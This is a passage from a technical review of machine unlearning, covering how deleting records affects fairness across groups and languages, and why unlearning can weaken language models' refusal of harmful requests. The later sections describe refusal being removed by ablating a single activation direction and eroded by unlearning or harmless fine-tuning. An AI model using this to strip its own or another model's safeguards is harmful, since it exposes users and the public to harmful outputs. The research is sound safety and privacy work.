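Losing records makes anything the model learns about B less reliable. Suppose the model estimates what share of B earns a high income, and the true share is 50%. The typical error of an estimate from n records is √(0.25 / n), which is 5 percentage points for 100 records and 7.1 for 50. In general, deleting a fraction f of a group multiplies this error by 1 / √(1 − f). Accuracy across all customers would hardly change, because the model still has 950 records.

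Deletion can also make the remaining records less representative of B. Suppose 50 of B's 100 members have high incomes, and 40 of the 50 requests come from them. Only 10 of the 50 remaining records then belong to high-income members, so their share falls from 50% to 20%. A model trained on these records would underestimate B's incomes. Counting each remaining B record twice would restore the group's weight in training, but the share of high incomes would still be 20%.

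Perfect unlearning does not prevent either effect. A model retrained from scratch on the 950 records would exactly meet the usual goal of unlearning, but it would still learn the same distorted picture of B.

### Sharded retraining and rare groups

Developers who plan ahead can avoid full retraining by restarting from a saved copy of the model. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced a version of this called SISA, or sharded retraining. The developer divides the data at random into equal parts called shards and trains a separate model on each, adding the data one slice at a time. The models then vote on every prediction. After a deletion request, the developer retrains only the model trained on that record.

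The drawback is that each model trains on only a fraction of the data. With five shards, each model gets about 20 of B's 100 records, and with 20 shards it gets about five. A's records shrink in the same proportion, but the 180 left with five shards may be enough to learn a pattern when 20 are not. As with DP, the small group loses more accuracy. In the *Machine Unlearning* experiments, accuracy on complex tasks fell as extra shards left fewer examples per class.

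Voting can widen the accuracy gap between A and B because it helps a group that most models classify correctly and hurts one that most models get wrong. Suppose each of five models classifies A's members correctly 90% of the time and B's members 40% of the time, and the models make their mistakes independently. The majority vote is then right 99% of the time for A but only 32% of the time for B.

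Koch and Soll tested sharded retraining on unbalanced data in 2023 and concluded that it "comes at the expense of minority classes". Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Machine Unlearning*, cite their work as evidence that fairness and sharded retraining are incompatible. Similarly, *Privacy Adhering Machine Un-learning in NLP* (2022) reports that on text, sharded retraining with five shards and 16 slices did much worse than an ordinary BERT model when both had only a small part of the training data. The researchers suspect that each model overfits the slice it is training on, learning the quirks of those few examples instead of general patterns.

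In *FairSISA*, Kadhe, Halimi and colleagues (2023) tested the method's effect on fairness in text models. They fine-tuned BERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2 to recognise toxic posts, using about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab split into one, three, five or seven shards. They compared error rates for posts that mention religion or race with those for posts that do not. Accuracy generally fell as the number of shards grew. The gap in error rates followed no steady trend, but it was often wider than for a single model. BERT with three shards, for example, consistently had a wider gap for religion.

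This comparison involved no deletion requests, so the wider gaps came from how the models were built. The experiment sharded only the fine-tuning data. Sharding a chatbot's pretraining data would mean training several large models, each on less text.

To narrow the gaps, Kadhe and colleagues adjusted the models' answers after training. A rule switches some predictions at random, with probabilities that depend on the prediction and on whether the post mentions the sensitive topic. They chose the probabilities to equalise error rates between the two kinds of post with the least loss of accuracy. Correcting each model's predictions before the vote generally gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness. A single rule based on all the models' answers together generally gave the highest accuracy, but it needs 2^(S+1) probabilities for S shards, or 256 for seven shards. Some combinations of answers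 will be rare, so a developer with few examples of a group may estimate their probabilities badly.

### Deleting one group's records from simple classifiers

Zhang and colleagues directly tested uneven deletion on small neural networks trained on census records, a bank's marketing records and records of criminal defendants. Each dataset covered between 7,215 and 48,842 people. The networks predicted outcomes such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers deleted half of either the advantaged or the disadvantaged group, defined by sex, race or age. They compared sharded retraining with full retraining and with a method that logs every weight change during training, then subtracts the changes from batches that contained deleted records.

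Zhang and colleagues mainly measured disparate impact, the share of the disadvantaged group that receives a favourable prediction divided by the same share for the advantaged group. If 20% of women and 40% of men get one, disparate impact is 0.5. A value of 1 means equal shares. Sharded retraining came closest to 1 in nine of ten cases. This seems to contradict Koch and Soll, but Zhang and colleagues used a special version that puts the people most likely to request deletion in the same shards. Losing their data then affects fewer of the votes, which may explain the result, though the paper leaves the cause to future work.

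The special version also requires the developer to predict who will ask for deletion, and grouping those people together can make individual shards unrepresentative. When Kadhe and colleagues built one balanced shard and left the others unbalanced, the gap in error rates was much wider than with random shards. The two studies used different data and different fairness measures, so it is unclear which result a developer should expect. A model can also give groups equal shares of favourable predictions and still be less accurate for one of them.

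In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, full retraining hardly changed fairness, even after they deleted half of a group. They made the group smaller without deliberately distorting its make-up, and in a dataset of tens of thousands of people, half a group is often still plenty to learn from. Randomly deleting 1% to 20% of all records also had no clear effect.

Models are less robust to deletions from smaller groups. Oesterling and colleagues trained logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs, on census records, defendants' records and a survey of high school students, grouping people by race. In the census data, the minority made up 10% of the records, so deleting 10% of all records from that group alone removed it entirely, and the model's performance dropped sharply. They warn of a feedback loop in which a model that serves a group badly prompts more of its members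 to leave, making the model even worse.

But when fewer records were deleted from the same data, ordinary unlearning methods made the model fairer. Oesterling and colleagues suggest that this can happen when the deleted records are unusual and had made the model generalise badly.

Qiao, Ding and colleagues (2025) deliberately look for such records in *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning*. They removed each record in turn from a linear model of the census data and found that the effect on fairness was almost unrelated to the effect on accuracy (a correlation of −0.11). They warn that completely removing every suspect record can create the opposite bias, so they adjust each record's weight by degrees. A company that receives a deletion request cannot remove a record partially, but it could reweight the records that remain.

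### Unlearning with a fairness penalty

Oesterling and colleagues' own remedy is a penalty during training. Let sᵢ be the model's raw score for person i. With n_A people in group A and n_B in group B, the penalty is

[(1 / (n_A × n_B)) × Σ (sᵢ − sⱼ)]²,

where the sum runs over every pair of one A member and one B member who have the same true outcome. The penalty is zero when such pairs get equal scores on average, so it pushes the model's error rates for the two groups together.

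A penalty like this makes unlearning harder. Many unlearning methods assume that each record adds a separate term to the training loss, so removing a record means cancelling one term. With 900 people in A and 100 in B, each member of B belongs to up to 900 pairs, and deleting that person changes the terms for all of those pairs.

The method calculates the combined effect of the deletion, including its effect on the pairs, and updates the weights in one step that takes the curvature of the loss into account. It also adds noise during training so that the unlearned model is statistically hard to tell from a retrained one. This guarantee has the same form as DP's.

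The method closely matched full retraining with the same penalty and ran 2 to 20 times faster. It had a smaller gap in error rates between groups than the methods without a penalty, with similar accuracy. However, the developer needs group labels for everyone in the data. The results also became unstable when deletion left very few minority records, because the penalty compares groups and needs enough people in each. The mathematical guarantee assumes a convex loss, so it does not cover language models.

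### Forgetting right-wing men

*Unlearning Under Imbalance* (Orsingher, De Min and colleagues, 2026) introduces FAIRGET, a test for models that take both images and text. It contains 4,000 invented people, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, with 40,000 face images and about 225,000 questions and answers. The researchers fine-tuned two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Idefics3-8B, on half of these people. The training questions covered traits such as income and political views but never age, gender or ethnicity, which the models could see only in the pictures.

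The researchers then had the models forget half of the people with a particular pair of traits, such as men with right-wing views. This distorts the data as in the income example. If 40% of both men and women were right-wing, forgetting half of the right-wing men would leave 25% of the remaining men right-wing, and a model could learn that men are less likely than women to be right-wing.

To measure this, they tested each model on the faces it had not trained on and calculated the demographic parity gap. For right-wing men, the gap is the difference between how often the model predicts right-wing views for men and for everyone else, and 0 is ideal. The table gives the results for forgetting right-wing men. Its two accuracy columns are percentages for Qwen.

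| Model version | Facts about forgotten people | Facts about other people | Gap, Qwen | Gap, Idefics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 74.9 | 67.2 | 4.25 | 7.08 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 17.2 | 67.6 | 30.42 | 22.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 63.1 | 57.5 | 1.24 | 9.12 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 42.8 | 61.8 | 6.61 | 25.19 |
| MIU, which uses group labels | 16.9 | 68.1 | 13.62 | 8.49 |
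| FAUN, the researchers' method | 34.8 | 57.6 | 0.18 | 1.02 |

Retraining produced the widest gap on Qwen and the second widest on Idefics. When the models forgot half of the adults with a low net worth, retraining also widened the gap, from 4.35 to 17.65 on Qwen and from 0.78 to 12.99 on Idefics. Much of the harm therefore comes from the remaining data, and an approximate method that matched retraining perfectly would reproduce it.

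Several approximate methods look fairer than retraining partly because they forget less. On Qwen, gradient ascent left a gap of only 1.24, but the model still answered 63% of questions about the forgotten people correctly. A method can also look fairer because it damages the model. In the test with low-net-worth adults, training Qwen to say "I don't know" cut the gap to 0.04, but its accuracy on people it should have remembered fell to 17%.

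De Min, Roy and colleagues (2025) introduced MIU in *Group-robust Machine Unlearning*, which studied image classifiers. They found that when one group dominates the forget set, the model becomes less accurate for that group. MIU reduces the link between a model's internal features and group membership, but it needs a group label for each example. On the language model Qwen, it forgot as thoroughly as retraining and left less than half the gap.

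FAUN needs no labels. It averages the model's internal activations for each person to be forgotten, then removes from those averages the directions in which the forget set stands out, since those mostly represent the dominant group. It adds what is left to a retained person's activations while training the model to give that retained person's answer. The model learns to respond to a forgotten face with someone else's details, which hides the true facts but could produce false ones about the forgotten person. Removing the group directions was essential for fairness, and without that step the gap on Qwen was 23.32.

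FAUN's benefit was uneven. For adults with a low net worth, its gap on Qwen was 7.10, wider than before unlearning and about the same as SimNPO's 7.30, and on Idefics SimNPO did better. After FAUN, Qwen also correctly answered about twice as many questions about forgotten right-wing men as the retrained model did. FAUN lowered Qwen's scores on a general test of image understanding, from 1,462 to 1,249 for perception and from 672 to 486 for cognition. SimNPO caused similar losses, so most of the decline comes from unlearning with a narrow retain set rather than from making unlearning fair.

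In another, less extreme forget set, right-wing men made up 75% and the rest came evenly from all groups. With this set, the gap on Qwen was 8.15 for FAUN and 20.22 for SimNPO.

### Erasing a whole group

Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, studied what happens when a model forgets a group altogether. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, and had it sort 19,962 celebrity photographs using captions for a young woman, a young man, an old woman and an old man. They then made it "forget" young women in three ways:

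- **Prompt erasure** deletes the caption for young women.
- **Prompt reweighting** deletes it and blends its content into the other three captions.
- **Refusal vector** removes from every image the direction that separates young women from everyone else.

After prompt erasure removed the caption for young women, CLIP's accuracy on old women rose by 61 to 71 points across three versions of the model, while its accuracy on young men barely changed. The researchers call this bias redistribution and attribute it to the way CLIP represents faces. They compared the groups' average representations using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity is 0.945 between young and old women and 0.885 between young women and young men. Without their own caption, young women tend to get the nearest remaining label, "old woman".

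The smallest CLIP model labelled only about 26% of old women correctly before erasure and 97% afterward. Erasure harms the young women, whom it causes the model to put in the wrong category. The model's accuracy on them is zero by design, which also explains why the researchers' parity gap, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst groups, rose from 0.73 to 0.97.

Haruna and colleagues present a geometric proof that no method that subtracts a direction can forget a group perfectly when the average representations of the forgotten and retained groups point in nearly the same direction. In CLIP, the similarity between these averages is 0.929. The proof concerns incomplete forgetting and does not establish that predictions must shift to a related group.

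The argument is also incomplete. It relies on an earlier theorem about erasing concepts and on the observation that the refusal vector left 64% of young women correctly labelled, without deriving the limit. Let μ_F and μ_R be the two averages, and let v be the direction of μ_F − μ_R, scaled to length 1. Subtracting each image's component along v changes the difference between the averages to

(μ_F − μ_R) − ((μ_F − μ_R) · v) v = 0,

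however similar they were at the start. High similarity alone therefore cannot explain the failure. The images also differ in other directions, and the method rescales them afterwards, so either of these could matter.

A simpler explanation for the shift in predictions after prompt erasure is that CLIP has to choose one of the remaining captions, so every young woman gets a wrong label. A chatbot can decline to answer or say that it does not know, so it need not move its predictions to a neighbouring group. The experiment also changed captions and representations without retraining any weights, and it used one dataset and one forgotten group. It is better evidence about which group would be affected in a language model than about how large the effect would be. Its result on which group is affected agrees with Su and colleagues' finding that damage from unlearning text depends on how close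 other text is in meaning.

### Unequal forgetting in text-only models

These experiments with one-sided deletion used small classifiers and models that process images of faces, not text-only language models. The effect could plausibly occur in text-only models too, because they can infer someone's group from a name, a dialect or a mention of religion, and distorted data would mislead them in the same way. Its size there is unknown. For text-only models, researchers have instead shown that unlearning protects some people's data less well than others'.

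Standard tests of unlearning remove randomly chosen data and then check whether the model still shows signs of having trained on it. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, argue that this underestimates the risk for minorities. They planted records containing personal information to stand in for minority data and found at least 20% more leakage from them, across several unlearning methods, datasets and model sizes. An average leakage score over randomly chosen data would hide this difference. The planted records are unusual by design, so the result shows that rare data are harder to remove. It applies to a demographic minority only to the extent that the minority's data are also rare.

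Language is another source of inequality. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU's questions and answers about invented authors into ten languages and fine-tuned Aya-Expanse, an eight-billion-weight model, on all of them. They then had it forget two authors in one language and tested it in all ten. The forgetting was mostly confined to that one language. After unlearning in English, the model gave a wrong answer in English about one author's prize but still correctly named the Prix Goncourt in French.

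Forgetting also transferred between languages more in one direction than the other. Unlearning in English reduced the probability of the forgotten answers in Russian to 0.38 of its earlier value, while unlearning in Russian reduced it in English to 0.20. Unlearning in Farsi carried over to Arabic (0.31), but unlearning in Arabic hardly affected Farsi. Forgetting transferred more between languages with similar grammar, though this similarity accounted for only about 12% to 16% of the variation (a correlation of 0.35 to 0.40).

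A company that tests deletion only in English could therefore leave someone's details available to people who ask in another language. This experiment may overstate the problem for people whose details appear only in English text, because its model had learned every fact separately in all ten languages, so there were more copies to remove.

Unlearning in every language would close that gap, but each run has side effects. Unlearning in English raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text by 0.55 on average across the ten languages, and unlearning in Farsi raised it by 1.44. The damage was sometimes greatest in a language other than the one used for unlearning. Unlearning in Hindi did the most damage to Farsi, and unlearning in English did the most damage to Indonesian.

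Unlearning stereotypes had different results from unlearning facts about authors. Farashah and colleagues used English multiple-choice questions to train the same model to answer "Unknown" instead of choosing stereotypes about nationalities. The model then chose stereotyped answers much less often in all ten languages. It may have lost the stereotypes themselves, or it may have learned a general habit of picking "Unknown", which would carry over easily between languages. The second explanation is plausible because the researchers had to add a term to the training to stop the model giving neutral answers to unrelated questions.

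## Why removing data can weaken refusal: evidence from inside the models

Unlearning can weaken refusal even when the forget set contains no refusals, such as when it consists of facts about invented authors. Researchers have looked inside the models to find out why. One explanation is that some neurons influence both privacy and refusal. Another is that unlearning shifts the model's activations in the opposite direction from safety tuning. Refusal may also depend on so few internal signals that many kinds of training can disturb it.

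### Neurons that influence two risks

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units called neurons. For every token, a neuron computes a number called its activation, multiplies a fixed pattern by that number, and adds the result to the layer's output. One neuron can contribute to many unrelated behaviours.

Meng, Cong and colleagues looked for neurons that influence two risks at once in seven cases from their study of side effects. One of these was the clearest loss of refusal after unlearning, in which NPO raised the misuse rate of Llama-3.2-1B from 37.1% to 50.2%. They searched the model's roughly 131,000 neurons in five steps:

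1. Pick a word that signals each risk. For misuse it was "Sure", so the probability that the model gives to "Sure" after a harmful request stands in for the misuse rate.
2. Score each neuron by its effect on that probability, averaged over 200 prompts. The score is roughly how much the probability changes when the neuron's activation goes from zero to its normal value.
3. Keep the neurons with the largest scores. The researchers enlarged the set in steps of 0.1% of all neurons until further additions hardly increased the effect of adjusting the whole set at once. This left 2,884 neurons for misuse and 787 for privacy.
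4. Find the neurons that are in both sets. There were 281.
5. Push the activation of each of these up and then down by a fixed amount, and record how both probabilities respond.

For 83 of the 281 neurons, higher activation increased one risk and reduced the other. For another 133, it moved both risks in the same direction, and the remaining 65 gave no clear result.

Two random sets of these sizes would share only about 17 neurons, but part of the overlap may come from the words used to select the neurons. The paper does not name the privacy word for this case, but the 787 neurons match the number that the researchers selected on the same model for answering "Yes" to scenarios that violate someone's privacy. "Sure" and "Yes" are both agreeable ways to begin a reply, so a neuron that favours any such beginning would score highly on both. That could explain the 133 neurons that moved the risks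 together, though not the 83 that moved them apart. If "Yes" was the privacy word, the "privacy" neurons affect how the model judges privacy violations and may not be the ones that store the data a person wants deleted.

If unlearning weakened refusal through shared neurons, it should have changed them more than other neurons. In all seven cases, the activations of the shared neurons did shift more than those of other neurons in the same layers with similar normal activations. In the four cases where a technique clearly made another risk worse, the neurons with opposite effects on the two risks shifted 1.14 to 2.19 times as much as the neurons that moved both risks together. In the two cases where the other risk improved, the neurons that moved both risks together shifted more.

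### Restoring and freezing the neurons

The researchers then tested whether undoing these shifts would undo the side effect. They ran the unlearned model on new harmful prompts, replaced the activations of the 83 neurons at the last token of each prompt with those of the original model, and measured the probability of "Sure" again. The share of the change that this undoes is

(P_unlearned − P_restored) / (P_unlearned − P_original).

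For the loss of refusal, this is (0.3085 − 0.2414) / (0.3085 − 0.2377), or 94.8%. The table shows all three cases that involved NPO. Its last column gives the average for 200 random sets of other neurons, with the same number from the same layers.

| Model and risk | Neurons restored | Probability before NPO | After NPO | After restoring | Change undone | Undone by other neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
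| Llama 1B, misuse | 83 | 0.238 | 0.309 | 0.241 | 94.8% | −3.5% |
| Llama 1B, agreement with stereotypes | 296 | 0.874 | 0.408 | 0.536 | 27.5% | 9.0% |
| Llama 8B, errors in recognising stereotypes | 82 | 0.082 | 0.114 | 0.098 | 49.2% | 3.5% |

The misuse result is striking because 83 neurons are about 0.06% of the model. The evidence is weaker for agreement with stereotypes, which NPO had reduced. Restoring the 296 neurons that move both risks together did not produce a statistically significant difference from restoring other neurons.

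The random sets show that it matters which 83 activations are replaced. But those sets contained only neurons with little influence on either risk, whereas the researchers chose the 83 partly for their influence on "Sure". A better test would restore 83 neurons that influence misuse but not privacy. If that undid as much of the rise, the connection with privacy would be irrelevant.

The restoration experiment also measured only the probability of a single word, not full replies. The researchers measured full replies in a second experiment, which they call conflict-aware freezing. They repeated the NPO training on the original model but kept the weights of the 83 neurons fixed, both those that determine each neuron's activation and those that hold the pattern it adds. Training continued until unlearning met the same target as before. The misuse rate was then 41.9%, compared with 50.2% after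 ordinary NPO and 37.1% before unlearning, so freezing prevented 63.4% of the rise. It could not prevent all of it, because a frozen neuron still responds to inputs from earlier layers, which had changed.

Freezing also helped in the four other cases where the researchers tried it, undoing between 35% and 196% of the increase in risk. A figure above 100% means the risk ended up lower than before the technique, which suggests that freezing does more than block one harmful pathway.

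NPO lowered Llama 1B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 48.0% to 46.5%, but only to 47.5% with the 83 neurons frozen. Freezing them therefore prevented about two-thirds of the loss, almost the same share as for refusal. These neurons may matter for many abilities, or freezing them may have made unlearning less disruptive overall. Freezing 83 other neurons would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers don't report doing this.

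*The Tug of War Within* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2024), from a different research group, reports similar overlaps. The researchers used four training methods to fine-tune four seven-billion-weight chat models to handle requests for private information better. In all 16 combinations, the models became worse at handling questions that touch on fairness, and in only ten did they become better at handling private requests. The researchers then found the individual weights that mattered most for both and set them to zero in the original models, without any training. Both scores rose in all four models. For Qwen2, the share of fairness questions handled well rose from 67% to 75%, and that of privacy questions from 74% to 84%.

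These results support the idea that privacy and fairness share parts of a model. But deleting the shared weights did not make both scores worse, as it should have if those weights were simply useful for both. Qian and colleagues argue that the deletion helps by separating the model's representations of privacy and fairness. Their experiment concerns ordinary fine-tuning and fairness, so it is only indirect evidence about unlearning and refusal.

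### Shifts in opposite directions

Meng, Chen and colleagues asked why a later technique, such as unlearning, sometimes reverses the benefit of an earlier one, such as safety tuning. They studied whole patterns of activation instead of single neurons.

They first looked for a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to each risk. For safety, they recorded a layer's activations at the last token of harmful and harmless requests, then subtracted one group's average from the other's. They scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction u for that layer. To check each direction, they shifted the starting model's activations slightly both ways along it. They kept the direction only if the shifts changed how likely the model was to start a reply with agreement rather than refusal.

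The researchers then looked for the layers where safety tuning relied on this direction. At a given layer, they moved the safety-tuned model's activations along u back to where they had been before the tuning and left everything else unchanged. If the model then leaned more towards agreement, they counted that layer as supporting the protection.

Finally, they compared the two updates. Let h₀, h₁ and h₂ be the activations for the same prompt in the starting model, after the first technique and after the second. The movements along u are

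a = u · (h₁ − h₀) and b = u · (h₂ − h₁),

and the compatibility score is

C = Σ(a × b) / Σa²,

summed over test prompts and over the layers that support both techniques. Suppose safety tuning moves an activation by 2 units and unlearning moves it back by 1. Then a = 2, b = −1 and C = −0.5, so unlearning has reversed half of the movement. A score below −1 means that the second technique pushed the activations back past their starting point, and a positive score means that both pushed the same way.

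The researchers calculated C for 11 sequences of techniques. It was negative in all eight where the earlier protection weakened and positive in the three where it did not. Two pairs of techniques appeared in both orders. On Llama 1B, C was −1.69 for RMU after DPO, and refusal weakened, while C was 0.39 for DPO after RMU, and the forgotten data did not come back.

The sign of the score C matched the outcome every time, but its size did not match the amount of damage. NPO after DPO had a score of −1.79 on Llama 1B, where it reversed 23% of the safety gain. On Gemma 2B, the same sequence had a score of only −0.05 but reversed 70% of the gain. The Gemma score comes from a single layer, so much of the damage may have happened in other layers. Meng, Chen and colleagues warn that the size of the score does not measure how much protection is lost.

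The choice of cases is a more serious limitation. Unlearning strengthened refusal in 15 of the 24 runs where it followed safety tuning, but none of those 15 is among the 11 sequences. If the explanation is right, unlearning should have pushed the activations in the same direction as safety tuning in those 15 runs, but this has not been tested.

### A penalty for pushing back

If opposed shifts cause the loss, preventing them should preserve refusal. Meng, Chen and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to the second technique's training, a method they call conflict-triggered directional retention. For each layer, the penalty is

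Σ max(0, −a × b)² / Σa²,

summed over a fixed set of example prompts, with more weight on the layers that matter most for the earlier protection. In the example above, −a × b is 2, so the penalty is 2² / 2² = 1. If unlearning had moved the activation forward by 1 instead, −a × b would be negative and the penalty would be zero. Unlearning can therefore change anything else about the model at no cost.

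The researchers applied the penalty to six sequences that had weakened the earlier protection. Four of these were unlearning after safety tuning. The table gives their harmful-response rates in per cent, with the last column calculated from the published regression rates:

| Sequence | Model | After safety tuning | After unlearning | After unlearning with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, then RMU | Llama 1B | 46.7 | 52.5 | 45.7 |
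| DPO, then NPO | Llama 1B | 46.7 | 51.0 | 38.6 |
| DPO, then NPO | Gemma 2B | 40.5 | 51.9 | 40.5 |
| Adversarial training, then NPO | Gemma 7B | 29.1 | 37.3 | 13.0 |

With the penalty, none of the four models was less safe than before unlearning, and each kept at least about 97% of the reduction in leaked author data. The other two sequences, in which adversarial training came second, gave similar results.

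On Gemma 7B, the harmful-response rate fell to less than half that of the safety-tuned model, although the penalty only discourages movement in the wrong direction. This may be partly because the penalty's example prompts come from the same collections as the test prompts. The researchers did not check whether the models refused more harmless requests, or compare the penalty with a simpler remedy, such as adding harmful requests and their refusals to the retain set.

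### How few directions carry refusal

A shift along one direction can only matter this much if refusal depends heavily on that direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found this dependence in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. Removing one direction from the models' activations stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones.

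Later work has complicated this picture. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from declining to help with crimes to declining questions that lack necessary information. The directions differed considerably, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6, but pushing a model along any of them had nearly the same effect, making it refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model worded its refusals.

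This shared control fits some side effects of unlearning. After NPO, Llama 8B and Gemma 2B refused both harmful and harmless requests more often, as a small shift along a common refusal direction would produce. The models that unlearned news articles with gradient difference or KL minimisation do not fit this pattern, because they refused harmful requests less often and harmless ones more often.

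Those models may have become worse at recognising harm, which appears to be separate from refusing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after formatting markers that chat software adds. At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model wrongly refused or answered it, while at the end of the whole prompt they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse.

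To show that the harmfulness and refusal signals have different effects, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the model's representation of a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", although the same push makes a model refuse the request itself. On Llama-2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Fine-tuning a model until it accepted harmful requests left its harmfulness signal almost unchanged.

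Meng, Chen and colleagues measured their safety direction at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal. The opposed shifts therefore probably affect the refusal signal, and the model may still represent the request as harmful. If so, a developer could repair refusal with a little extra safety tuning, or use the surviving harmfulness signal to screen requests. Nobody has yet measured both signals before and after unlearning to see which it damages.

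If refusal depends on only a few directions, the noise in DP fine-tuning should affect it less than the content of the private data does. This inference is tentative because the directions in these studies are in activations, while DP-SGD adds noise to weight updates.

### When models unlearn refusal on one subject

If refusal depends on a few shared directions, it would also be hard to change on one subject alone. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) considers the case where developers want a model to answer questions it would normally decline, as a medical chatbot might need to. The researchers used NPO to reduce refusals on one subject in two seven-billion-weight models, then measured refusals on six other subjects.

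Unlearning refusals on one subject also affected refusals on others. After the models unlearned refusals on general safety, refusals of questions involving religious bias fell by more than half in one model and by more than a third in the other. After they unlearned refusals on cybersecurity, the clearest side effect was on general safety, and most other subjects changed little. Scores on MMLU fell by about one point at most, so the models lost little general ability.

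The researchers had compared the internal patterns for each subject in one of the original models. In an early layer, the pattern for cybersecurity was most similar to the one for general safety, while the pattern for general safety resembled those for all the other subjects. The damage spread to subjects with similar patterns, which suggests that a developer could predict where it would spread. But the comparison covers only two unlearned subjects, so the match could be a coincidence.

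Adding examples of refusals on the other subjects to the retain set led to what Mushtaq and colleagues describe as a large but incomplete recovery of refusal. The recovery was uneven. In one model, refusals on cybersecurity returned to their original level, while refusals of biased questions regained less than a third of what they had lost.

This experiment deliberately made the models forget refusals, whereas a person's deletion request would contain ordinary facts. The result still shows that NPO's effect on refusal can extend well beyond the text in the forget set. It also supports including refusals on many subjects in the retain set as an easy precaution when handling deletion requests.

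### Drift from any further training

Shared neurons and opposed shifts might not be specific to unlearning, since harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusal. If fine-tuning did this through random weight changes that occasionally hit something refusal needs, refusal should decline gradually. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reviews evidence that the decline is often abrupt and depends on the task. Some models lost much of their refusal within five training steps, while others kept it for several steps and then lost it quickly.

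*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* tracked models' weights throughout harmless fine-tuning and found that they drifted steadily towards directions associated with unsafe behaviour, with some training examples contributing more than others. *RefusalGuard* (2026) examines how such training could change activations. It might move the activations for harmful requests away from the region that triggers refusal, or it might rotate or squeeze the region itself. The movement away from the region closely resembles the opposed shifts that Meng, Chen and colleagues found after unlearning.

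*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested how much direct conflict with safety matters by fine-tuning safety-tuned models on harmless examples whose gradients conflicted with safety to different degrees. In one setting, the harmful-response rate was 83.0% after training on the most conflicting examples and 54.2% after the least conflicting ones. Even the least conflicting examples pushed the rate above 52% in every setting. Direct conflict made the damage worse, but a model could lose much of its refusal without it.

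Opposed shifts are therefore better understood as a description of how refusal weakens than as a cause specific to unlearning. Meng, Chen and colleagues did not compare unlearning with harmless fine-tuning, so their results cannot show whether unlearning produces these shifts more often than other training does.

Meng, Cong and colleagues ran that comparison for the Llama 1B case, and maths training of similar size slightly lowered the misuse rate, so general drift probably doesn't explain that one rise. But maths may be an unusually harmless control, since it made one model much safer in the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues. Training Llama 1B on several different tasks would be a more convincing control.

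The same case is also hard to explain by a general loss of ability, because the model kept most of its general knowledge. The freezing experiment leaves some doubt about this, since protecting the 83 neurons preserved general knowledge and refusal to a similar degree. General damage remains the simplest explanation for the models that unlearned news articles, and nobody has examined their neurons or activations.

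### Selected cases and lucky runs

The two main studies of unlearning share a lead author and most of their research group. The largest models they applied it to have eight billion weights, far fewer than leading commercial chatbots. Each result also comes from a single training run, and outcomes can vary a lot between runs.

Two versions of the paper by Meng, Chen and colleagues report different effects of unlearning on refusal. On Llama 1B, RMU after DPO reversed 102% of the safety gain in one version and 31% in the other. On Gemma 2B, NPO after DPO lowered the harmful-response rate by half a point in one version and raised it by 11.4 points in the other. In 5 of the 24 runs with unlearning after safety tuning, the versions differ on whether refusal became stronger or weaker. The analysis of directions uses the version with the 31% figure. Some of the differences may come from changes in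 scoring, but the effect on a particular model is clearly not stable.

This instability probably exaggerates the benefits of freezing and of the penalty. The researchers applied both remedies to cases they had picked because a technique had made another risk worse. A bad result in one run is partly bad luck, so retraining the same model with no remedy would often have given a better one. Bad luck is unlikely to explain everything, since all 11 retrained models improved, and it cannot explain the 94.8% result, which involved no retraining. Repeating the Llama 1B run several times with the 83 neurons frozen, with 83 others frozen and with none frozen would show how much of the improvement comes from freezing those 83 neurons.
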